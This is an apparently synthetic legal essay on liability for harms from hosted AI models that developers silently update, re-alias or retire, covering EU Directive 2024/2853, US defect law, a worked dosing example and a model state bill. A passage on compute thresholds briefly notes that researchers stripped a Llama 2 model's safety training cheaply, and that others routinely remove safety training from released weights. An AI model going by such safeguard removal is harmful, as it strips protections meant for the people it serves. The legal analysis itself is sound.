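# Liability for harms caused by retired and silently updated AI models

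## How deployed AI models change, and what product liability law assumes

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for injuries it causes. Judges and legislators developed it around goods that leave the factory in a fixed form, such as lawnmowers or pills. Most people, however, use AI models over the internet, and the models run on computers that the developer controls. The developer can change a model between one question and the next, or shut it down permanently. Someone hurt by a lawnmower can usually have an expert witness examine it, but someone harmed by following a chatbot's advice may find two years later that the version that gave it no longer exists and that nobody outside the company knows which version it was.

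In the United States, product liability is mostly state law made by judges. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, summarises that law in its Restatements of Torts, which many state courts follow. The European Union replaced its product liability directive in 2024, and each member state must write the new one into its national law.

### What can change behind a model's name

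Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers change the weights by training the model further, for instance to make it follow instructions more closely. They can also store the existing weights less precisely, which is called quantization. This reduces the cost of computing each answer but can change some of the answers.

Users interact with a model's weights through a system that includes other parts, some of which a developer can edit in minutes. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Adding a line that tells the model to refer all questions about children to a pharmacist would change its dosing answers without changing any weights. Safety filters are separate programs that screen questions and answers and block some of them. Retrieval software fetches documents for the model to draw on,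 such as a drug label, so a new edition of the label can produce a new answer. Routing software sends each question to one of several models, often a cheaper one for easy questions and a more expensive one for hard ones.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to deployed AI models into three layers. The model layer holds the weights and their precision. The system layer holds the prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, the tools the model may use, and the amount of computing it may use for an answer. The surface layer is the product people see. For example, a company's chatbot may behave differently from its API, the connection through which other firms' software calls the model. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance rules attach mainly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer. This gap matters to an injured person because a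 developer may truthfully testify that the weights stayed the same all year, even though the system that gave the dangerous answer changed in March.

A silent update, in their definition, is a change that materially affects what users see and that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date. An unannounced change to a safety filter counts, even if the model's weights stay the same.

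Developers have good reasons to keep updating their models. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that a model left unchanged gradually becomes less suited to a changing world. They also reject telling users about every change, because the many notices would obscure the few that matter. Users learn over time when to trust a system and where it goes wrong, and Ferrario and Hatherley are concerned that an update can make this knowledge outdated without users noticing.

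### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the developer can point to a different snapshot at any time. Product names are usually aliases, and so are many of the model names that programmers write into their software.

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the Chinese developer's public record of its models, shows that the model behind the alias "deepseek-chat" changed ten times in nineteen months. Programmers could use the same name throughout that period.

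| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Score on a test of following instructions up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on a mathematics test up from 55% to 71% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat model with a separate coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics and coding |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, same way of calling it |
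| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning, writing and translation |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" mode; the name now meant the second |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | New model, non-thinking mode |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | New model, non-thinking mode |

The name pointed to V2.5-1210 for only sixteen days and to V3.1-Terminus for only seven. In April 2026 DeepSeek switched it to V4-Flash and set 24 July 2026 as the date the name would stop working.

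DeepSeek announced each switch in a dated log, so this is alias drift, not silent updating. A software firm that read the log could use the date of a faulty answer to identify the model that produced it, but a patient using that firm's app would have no reason to know the log existed.

The model behind a name can also change when the name includes a version number. DeepSeek launched "deepseek-v4-flash" in April 2026 and switched the name to a retrained model on 31 July. On 10 September it retired that model and temporarily routed the name to V4.1-Flash.

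### Deprecated, retired and deleted models

A deprecated model is still available, but its developer has announced plans to withdraw it. A retired model is no longer available to users, though the developer may keep the weights. A deleted model is one whose weights the developer has destroyed, so nobody can run it again unless someone else has a copy. An expert may therefore still be able to test a retired model, but usually can't test a deleted one.

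Retirement dates can also differ by company. Other firms, called hosts, often sell access to a developer's model, and their customers may still rely on it after the developer has retired it from its own service. Abraham and Bucknall, whose Silent Updates Scorecard grades developers and hosts on what they disclose, found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere, a Canadian developer, retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock served it until August 2026.

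Companies that host a model can also change its behaviour. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on each. Together AI discloses the compressed number format in which it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, another host, does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, and OpenAI can neither update nor withdraw those copies. Released weights resemble traditional goods more than hosted models do, because they leave the developer's control in a fixed form and others may then modify them. Developers keep the most control over hosted models, and silent updates, as Abraham and Bucknall define them, occur only in those models.

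### Negligence, strict liability and the time of sale

An injured person in the United States can usually sue on two grounds, negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the seller is liable if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the seller was careful. A claimant without access to a company's internal information would often prefer strict liability because it requires no proof of who knew what and when.

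American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the plant with a crack. It has a design defect when the design is too dangerous, so that every unit shares the fault. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, while others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A product has a warning defect when the seller failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. EU law instead applies a single test, whether the product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect.

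Design and warning defects are the most important categories for an AI model, because all users of a snapshot get the same weights and so a tendency to misstate doses is present in every copy. A manufacturing defect is easier to imagine in deployment, for example when a host loads a corrupted file or runs the model at a lower precision than the developer specified. One could argue for a much broader category of manufacturing defect, on the grounds that a developer intends every dosing answer to be right, so every wrong answer departs from what it intended. Developers would then be strictly liable for any error that a safety measure was meant to prevent, however good the measure was, which would give them a reason to build fewer safety measures.

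Courts normally judge a defect as of the time of sale. The Second Restatement's strict liability rule, published in 1965 and adopted by most states, covers a product that reaches the user without substantial change from the condition in which it was sold. Under the Third Restatement of 1998, the test is whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". The EU's 1985 directive used the time when the maker put the product into circulation. This makes sense for a lawnmower, because the seller is responsible for the machine it sold but not for a blade the owner fitted ten years later.

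The Restatements assume that a product is handed over, which never happens with a hosted model, so it is hard to say when the sale took place. It could be the day the user opened an account, the day the developer released the snapshot, or the moment of each answer. A user might sign up in January, before a faulty update in June. If the sale took place in January, strict liability may not cover the later fault. If each answer is a new supply, the time-of-sale rule hardly limits the developer's liability.

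The EU changed its rule in a 2024 directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer kept control of a product after launch, a court may look beyond the launch date, up to the moment that control ended. An update may also be a substantial modification, in which case the product counts as newly placed on the market.

Negligence depends less on any single date, because a court can examine whether a company was careless when it launched a model, when it learned of a fault, or when it replaced one version with another.

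### Whether an AI model is a product

Strict liability covers products, not services. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property but lets courts extend the term to other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. For decades, courts generally treated software disputes as contract matters under the user agreement (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026). They also refused to treat ideas and words as products, including a video game's story and the text of Dungeons & Dragons books.

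Social media companies were the first to lose some of that protection. In 2023 a California state judge held that their platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against the companies. That year a federal judge in California compared some of the platforms' functions to tangible goods and let product liability claims proceed. In March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms.

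The leading decision on liability for a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent long periods talking to characters on the Character.AI app. The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app's design included no age checks, gave characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Judge Conway also found a plausible duty of care, because the defendants had released something that they could control and that created a foreseeable risk. That reasoning suits hosted models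 well, since their developers keep control after release.

Google was also a defendant. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge thought Google could be liable as the maker of a component part, because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app's design and helped to integrate its models. Under the same theory, a developer whose model runs inside another firm's app could also be liable.

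*Garcia* has limits as a precedent because the court ruled on a motion to dismiss, where a judge takes the claimant's allegations as true and asks only whether the law would then give a remedy. No jury heard the evidence. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this suit and those of several other families. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, October 2026) reports that Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy. When an app's company cannot pay, the only claim worth bringing may be one against the maker of the model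 the app uses.

Later cases have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In February 2026 the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", which McWaters and Stubblefield read as a sign that courts are willing to embrace the product theory. That is weak evidence, because an order coordinating cases does not decide their merits. In April a federal judge let another suit against OpenAI proceed, but Courthouse News reported that he was deciding only whether it should wait for a similar case in state court. In October 2026 OpenAI urged a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025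 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

A wrong dose is hard to place on either side of the line that Judge Conway drew. The developer will call it information, like a misprint in a reference book. The claimant will say that the fault lies in how the developer built and tested a system for answering medical questions, and that the wrong dose only revealed the fault. An update may strengthen the claimant's argument, because an error that a developer can cut tenfold by switching versions looks more like a property of the system than an opinion it expressed.

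The EU's 2024 directive largely settled the debate by counting software as a product, including software that people use over a network.

### A worked example

The following case is invented, with round figures to make the effect of each date easy to see. It resembles a real suit, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice and that he delayed care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

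A developer launches a health assistant on 1 March 2027. The assistant's name is an alias that points to a snapshot, version A. The assistant answers 100,000 questions a day about medicine doses, and version A gets 1 in 2,000 wrong, or 50 a day. The developer discovers the error in its own tests on 1 June.

On 1 July the developer silently points the alias to version B. The old error now appears in 1 answer in 20,000, or 5 a day. Version B also misstates children's doses, which version A did not do, in 1 answer in 10,000, or 10 a day. Wrong answers fall from 50 a day to 15, but some parents who would have had a correct answer in June get a wrong one in July.

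By the time of the switch, version A has given about 6,100 wrong answers through the assistant, 1,500 of them after the tests revealed the problem. Many would do no harm, because the user checks the label or the mistake is small.

A pharmacy chain has built the same model into its own app. Its programmers wrote version A's fixed identifier into the software, so the app keeps using version A after the switch on 1 July, until the developer retires that version on 1 February 2028, eight months after the tests.

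| Claimant | Date of harm | Source of the wrong answer | Position of the developer on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 April 2027 | Version A, through the assistant | Its tests have not yet revealed the error |
| 2 | 20 June 2027 | Version A, through the assistant | It has known of the error for 19 days and has not switched |
| 3 | 10 July 2027 | Version B's new error, through the assistant | It switched versions 9 days earlier, without notice |
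| 4 | 1 December 2027 | Version A, through the pharmacy app | It has known of the error for six months and still supplies version A |

All four sue in March 2029. Claimant 1 is just inside the two-year limit that many American states set for personal injury suits. By then version A has been out of service for thirteen months, and only the developer knows whether it kept the weights.

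## When an update makes a new product, and who counts as its maker

In the worked example, the developer switched its health assistant from version A to version B on 1 July 2027 without changing the name. A court could treat the switch as a repair of the product launched on 1 March, as a fresh sale, or as the launch of a new product. If it is a repair, the March date still applies for judging whether the product was defective and for counting time limits. If it is a fresh sale or a new product, the July date applies instead. A new product may also have a new maker if another company made the change.

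American courts have no settled rule for deciding when a software update makes a new product. The EU has a written rule, which takes effect on 9 December 2026.

### Control and substantial modification in the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault when a defective product kills or injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable under the directive for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

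Software counts as a product under Article 4(1), but the maker of a dosing assistant would certainly cite an exception in recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Under that recital, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of media files or e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

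A chatbot's answer about dosing is like the newspaper column in that it does harm only when somebody acts on it. But a person wrote the column and the newspaper only printed it, whereas a model generates its answer by running. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", so the better reading seems to be that the answer is a fault of the software. Otherwise the directive would cover AI systems by name but exclude most of what a language model does.

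Most of the dates depend on whether the manufacturer still has control of the product. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies updates or modifies the product, authorises or consents to someone else doing so, or is merely able to supply updates. The developer of a hosted model therefore keeps control for as long as it serves the model, even if it never changes anything. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to an outside component just because it made the connection technically possible or failed to forbid it.

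Under Article 7(2), a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider, among other circumstances, the date of launch or, if the manufacturer kept control afterwards, the date its control ended. This helps claimant 3, who received a wrong answer about a child's dose because of an error that did not exist in March. The court can consider the assistant as it stood in July, and the developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after launch, because Article 11(2) removes that defence for software under its control.

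When a developer updates its own hosted model, a court may be able to find a defect without deciding whether the update made a new product. But that classification still determines whether the new directive covers a model launched before December 2026, when a victim's right to compensation expires, and whether an outside company that altered a model becomes its manufacturer.

Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification. If EU or national product safety rules already set a threshold for the product, that threshold applies. If they don't, a change is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

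- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.
- It introduces a hazard that was not there before, turns an existing hazard into a different kind, or makes harm more likely or more serious.

Version B cut the old dosing error tenfold, which is a change in performance. The developer would say that it foresaw, in its March risk assessment, regular retraining to make the answers more accurate. Claimant 3 would reply that the developer foresaw fewer errors but not a new kind of error about children.

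The second condition depends on how specifically the court describes the hazard. If the hazard is "a wrong dose", version B reduced the risk because it gave fewer wrong answers overall. If it is "a wrong dose for a child", version B created a new hazard, which is enough even if the total risk falls. Recital 39 would count any modification that changes the product's risk profile, but the articles prevail over the recitals where they differ.

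The first condition compares the updated product with the original, not with the previous version. This matters for a name like "deepseek-chat", under which the model changed ten times in nineteen months. Each change might be small, but the last model could be very different from the first. A developer therefore cannot avoid the test by updating in small steps, though it can by writing a very broad risk assessment at the start.

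Under Article 17, a victim's right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. After a substantial modification, the ten years run from the date of the modified product. Within that period, the victim has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In the worked example, the right would expire on 1 March 2037, or on 1 July 2037 if version B was a new product. Four months will rarely matter, but if an assistant launched in 2027 is still running in 2038 after dozens of minor updates, then on a literal reading, the claim of a person it injures in 2038 would have expired before the injury.

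In the United States, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally frees makers of small aircraft from liability 18 years after delivery, but the period starts again for any replacement part that allegedly caused the accident. A similar rule for AI would restart the period only for the component that changed, such as a new safety filter.

### Models launched before 9 December 2026

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text put the cutoff at after 9 December, and some summaries still repeat that date. Under that wording, neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December, because the old directive continues to govern only products placed on the market before that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May.

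Most models in use today went on the market before the cut-off. Suppose a developer launches a hosted model in October 2026 and updates it in February 2027, and the updated model injures someone in March.

If the February update was a substantial modification, the European Union's new directive should apply. Under its recital 40, a product substantially modified by a software update, or by an AI system's continuous learning, counts as supplied on the date of the change. If the update was minor, the 1985 directive applies, and the victim is much worse off. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software, and it frees the manufacturer from liability if the defect probably arose after launch. An error introduced by the February update would fall within that defence.

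The victim has two ways around this. One is to argue that the new snapshot is a separate product, launched in February, rather than a modified version of the old model. Developers often treat snapshots as separate products, since they give each one its own identifier and may sell several at once. The argument is strong when the weights are new, but weak when the developer has only edited a filter or a system prompt. It is also weaker for someone who used an alias, because that person signed up for the assistant rather than a particular snapshot.

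The other is to argue from the date the victim became a customer. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, applies "placing on the market" to each individual item, not to a type of product. A lawnmower that leaves the factory in 2027 falls under the new directive even if the design dates from 2020. By analogy, a person who opened an account in January 2027 received a product then. But a hosted model has no individual units, and a court that accepted the analogy would apply different laws to two people who got the same wrong answer on the same day if only one of them had opened an account before the new directive took effect.

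All of this depends on whether the victim's country has put the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) grouped the 27 member states by their progress in doing so, less than four months before the deadline.

| Position in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
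| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, later scheduled a vote on a product liability bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, that the new German rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria published a draft, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

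When a state misses the deadline for writing a directive into national law, victims there cannot sue a developer on the directive alone, because a directive binds governments, not private companies. Austrian courts, for example, would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording permits. If that interpretation did not give the victim a claim, they could seek damages from the state for the delay.

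### Other tests for a changed model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has its own definition of substantial modification for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices. Before selling one, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of substantial changes.

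Unlike the directive's fallback test, this test does not require any increase in danger, so an update that makes a high-risk system more accurate could count. If a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment do not count. The difference between the tests can affect compensation because the directive uses the threshold in product safety law where one exists. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. Until then, courts will probably rely on the directive's own test or the similar one in the EU's general product safety regulation.

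*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, drew on input from members including Apple and Microsoft. It applies the test for substantial change to a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether the change is substantial depends on what the vendor anticipated in its first assessment, so providers have an incentive to define that assessment broadly. The test is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots because they have no such assessment to serve as a baseline.

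In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another that uses the rating to set its alarms afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then work less well, though nobody has changed them and neither vendor has made a substantial modification. Ferrario and Hatherley describe more generally how retraining and recalibration can stay within the limits of the original assessment and still change how far a doctor should rely on the results.

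Product safety law has long distinguished maintenance from new products. Under the Blue Guide, software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Recital 42 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by Prighter, separates repairs, which need not be substantial modifications, from a manufacturer's upgrades, which may be. A developer that switches an alias to a retrained model usually intends both to fix known errors and to add abilities, so the label in its release notes is poor evidence of whether the update is maintenance.

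Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification. If the original took 10^25 operations, the company would have to use over 3.3 × 10^24. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, uses a tiny fraction of that.

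The threshold is easy to apply but does not measure how dangerous a change is. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes made at deployment, such as a new system prompt. The guidelines set duties under the AI Act, not liability, so a court deciding a compensation claim should give them little weight.

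American courts developed their rules on altered products in cases about machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was caught inside. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible when a third party's substantial modification made a safe product defective. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that the manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn. Courts in some other states hold the manufacturer liable if it could have foreseen the alteration. Under that approach, a developer that publishes model weights would have difficulty avoiding liability, because one reason to publish weights is to let others modify them.

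### Developer, host, deployer and fine-tuner

Several companies may have had a hand in a single wrong answer. Their positions under the directive are as follows.

| Company | When it is liable | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | As manufacturer of the model, or of a defective component in another company's product | Proving that the defect came from the other company's design or instructions |
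| Deployer | As manufacturer of an app that carries its name | None for faults in the model, but it can seek repayment from the developer |
| Host | As importer, as manufacturer if it rebrands or substantially modifies the model, otherwise as distributor | A distributor can identify a liable company established in the EU |
| Fine-tuner | As manufacturer, if it substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and then supplies it commercially | Proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect |

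Claimant 4 got a wrong dose from version A through the pharmacy chain's app. Nobody had modified version A. The chain is the manufacturer of the app, because Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer to include anyone who puts its name on a product. The developer is the manufacturer of a defective component. Under Article 12 they are jointly and severally liable, so the claimant can collect the full amount from either one and leave them to divide the cost.

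The chain cannot excuse itself by showing that it could not have detected the error. The developer cannot blame the chain for staying on an old version, since the error was in version A from the first day and did not come from the chain's design. A clause in the app's terms of use cannot reduce what either company owes the claimant. But if the chain agreed in its contract with the developer to bear all losses, it may be unable to recover them, even though only the developer knew about the error.

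Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek repayment from that company. The rule protects companies with fewer than 50 staff, so it will help a startup that sells a specialised medical model but not the large developers.

If the chain had used the alias, its app would have switched to version B on 1 July. The developer would have made the change, but the chain would still be responsible for it as the app's manufacturer, because it presents the model as part of its own product. Pinning a snapshot protects a deployer from the untested errors an alias can introduce, but it keeps known errors in place for longer.

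#### Hosts that outlast the developer's retirement date

AWS Bedrock continued to list Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic's own listing ended. For Cohere's command-r model the gap was 338 days, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public notice reconciling the two dates. Both periods ended before the directive takes effect, but similar gaps are likely in the future.

Suppose the pharmacy chain had bought version A through a host that kept it available until 23 June 2028, 143 days after the developer retired it on 1 February. A patient gets a wrong dose on 1 May. The developer is still liable if version A contained the error at launch, because retiring a model does not end responsibility for defects it already had. The right to compensation would expire only in 2037.

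The retirement date matters for faults that arise later. If the host compresses the weights in March 2028 and the compression causes a new kind of error, the claimant must show who controlled the model at that point. The developer kept control if it could still send the host an updated version, or if it had consented to the compression. Otherwise the host becomes the manufacturer if the modification was substantial. The contract between developer and host should settle who had control, but the claimant will not have seen it.

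A host that only passes the model on is less exposed to liability. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) describes a cascade in which claimants turn first to manufacturers and modifiers, then to importers and the manufacturer's EU representatives, and only later to distributors. If the developer is outside the EU and a host was the first to offer the model there, the host may be the importer, and importers are liable for defects alongside the manufacturer. If the host is a distributor, a claimant who cannot find a liable company in the EU can ask it to name one. The host becomes liable if it does not do so within a month, and naming a developer with no EU establishment does not appear to be enough. Denmark proposes to keep its own stricter rule, under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. The law firm Reed Smith questions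 whether the directive permits this.

#### Weights that nobody can withdraw

People may still be running downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b in 2036, whether or not OpenAI still supports it. Whether OpenAI would be liable for them under the directive depends first on the exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist or university that shares weights will usually qualify. A company is less certain to qualify, because the directive treats free supply as commercial when it has a business character, and a company may release weights partly to attract customers to its paid service. Some licences also restrict how people may use the weights, which does not fit the recitals' description of open-source software as software that people can freely run, modify and share.

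If the exemption applies, only the company that builds the weights into a product is liable for their defects. If it does not, the developer is liable as well, and the next issue is whether it still has control after release. Control probably ends on release, so the court would judge the weights as of that date. Users must usually replace the whole file to get improved weights, and may have built their own changes on the old one, so publishing a new version is more like selling a new model of lawnmower than updating a phone. The counterargument is that a phone maker keeps control under the directive because it can supply updates, even though it cannot force customers to install them. A developer that regularly publishes improved weights has a similar ability, even though it cannot change copies on other people's computers.

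A company that fine-tunes released weights and sells the result becomes a manufacturer if the change was substantial. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part that its modification did not affect. This defence works well for a rebuilt car, because a mechanic who replaced the brakes can show that the steering failed. But fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for many tasks, so training it to write Dutch legal letters might also alter its answers about medicine. If the model gave a wrong drug dose, the fine-tuner would have to test the original and modified models on the same dosing questions and show that both made the same mistake. It can do this at any time with released weights, but not if it fine-tuned a hosted model that the developer has since deleted.

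These rules leave gaps, particularly for financial losses and for claims based on fault. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive to ease fault-based claims but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved.

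### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as draft text that American state legislatures could adopt. It concerns frontier models, which it defines as models that work across at least two areas of human thought and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control.

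Section 4 makes these models products even when a company delivers them as a service. It also attributes harmful outputs to the model and bars the defence that the model acted autonomously. Section 5 makes the developer the manufacturer unless the developer proves that a third party substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. If several developers contributed, including one that released the weights, each is a manufacturer. Section 6 makes developers, distributors (including hosts) and deployers jointly and severally liable where their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to justify legal responsibility. The companies can recover from one another according to their contributions, but a contract that requires a deployer to cover the developer's liability is void.

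In claimant 4's case, the chain and the developer would both be liable, much as in the EU, but the chain could not have waived its rights by contract. The institute argues that developers use such waivers to shift liability to companies with little ability to test the models they buy.

Developers will object that the exception in section 5 would almost never apply. Only a change that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen counts as a substantial alteration. Routine fine-tuning and prompt changes never count, and neither does any modification that the developer should have known its release would enable. People have been removing safety training from released weights for years, so a developer could be liable for what a stranger deliberately did to its model. The institute would answer that the developer alone decides whether to release weights and can weigh this risk beforehand.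 That is a fair answer for a very dangerous model. For other models, the rule might cause developers to stop publishing weights, and models with published weights are the only ones that an injured person's expert can always test later.

Another objection is to joint and several liability, which many states limited from the 1980s onwards because a defendant with a small share of the blame could end up paying everything. Under the bill, a local pharmacy whose app used a bankrupt developer's model could owe the full award and have nobody to recover it from. If the pharmacy didn't pay, though, the injured person would bear the loss, and the pharmacy is better placed to insure against it.

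The rule on outputs will also face a First Amendment challenge. A legislature can redefine "product", but it cannot override constitutional protection for speech. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that their chatbot's words were protected speech, and Judge Conway declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case. Legislatures can regulate a design that lacks age checks more easily than a chatbot's statements about medicine.

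Section 10 avoids the EU's difficulty with older models. The bill would apply to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model, so nobody would need to decide whether an update was substantial to know which law applies. This works well for hosted models, which the developer can fix or withdraw before the law takes effect. But a developer that released weights years earlier would face liability for copies it cannot recall.

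## The duty to warn of dangers discovered after release

The developer in the worked example learned of version A's dosing error on 1 June 2027 but told nobody, and its assistant gave 1,500 more wrong answers before the developer switched it to version B on 1 July. Claimant 2, who was harmed on 20 June, can argue that the developer should have warned of the error, whether or not the later switch created a new product. This argument relies on the post-sale duty to warn, which requires a seller that learns of a danger after the sale, or should have learned of it, to take reasonable steps to tell the people at risk. In the United States the duty is part of negligence law.

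### From car brakes to farm machinery

The modern duty goes back to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959). Within weeks of the launch of the 1953 Buick, dealers found that its power brakes could fail without warning. A sealing ring hardened with age and cold, the brake fluid escaped, and the pedal went to the floor. General Motors sent its dealers a bulletin and supplied free repair kits, nearly 8,000 in the last quarter of 1953. Dealers fitted the kits whenever a 1953 Buick came in for service, without telling the owner. A dealership manager testified that it was "a hush thing" and that Buick had forbidden him to write to owners.

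In January 1954 the brakes failed on a Buick whose defect had not yet been repaired. The owner took it to the dealership, where a manager forgot about the brakes and drove it into a mechanic, Robert Comstock, who lost a leg. The trial judge ruled for General Motors because the manager's carelessness had come between the company's conduct and the injury. The state supreme court disagreed, holding that a jury could find the company negligent for not promptly warning buyers once it discovered a hidden, life-threatening defect soon after launch, even if nobody could have foreseen the defect when the company built the car. General Motors argued that a warning would have changed nothing, since the owner already knew his brakes had failed. The court answered that an owner who had been warned would probably have had the brakes repaired before they failed.

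General Motors had in effect silently updated only the cars that happened to come in. A developer that points an alias to a better snapshot reaches every user of the alias at once. But the pharmacy chain, whose app still calls version A by its fixed identifier, is like a Buick owner who has not visited the dealer. The switch also doesn't help anyone still following an answer that version A gave in May.

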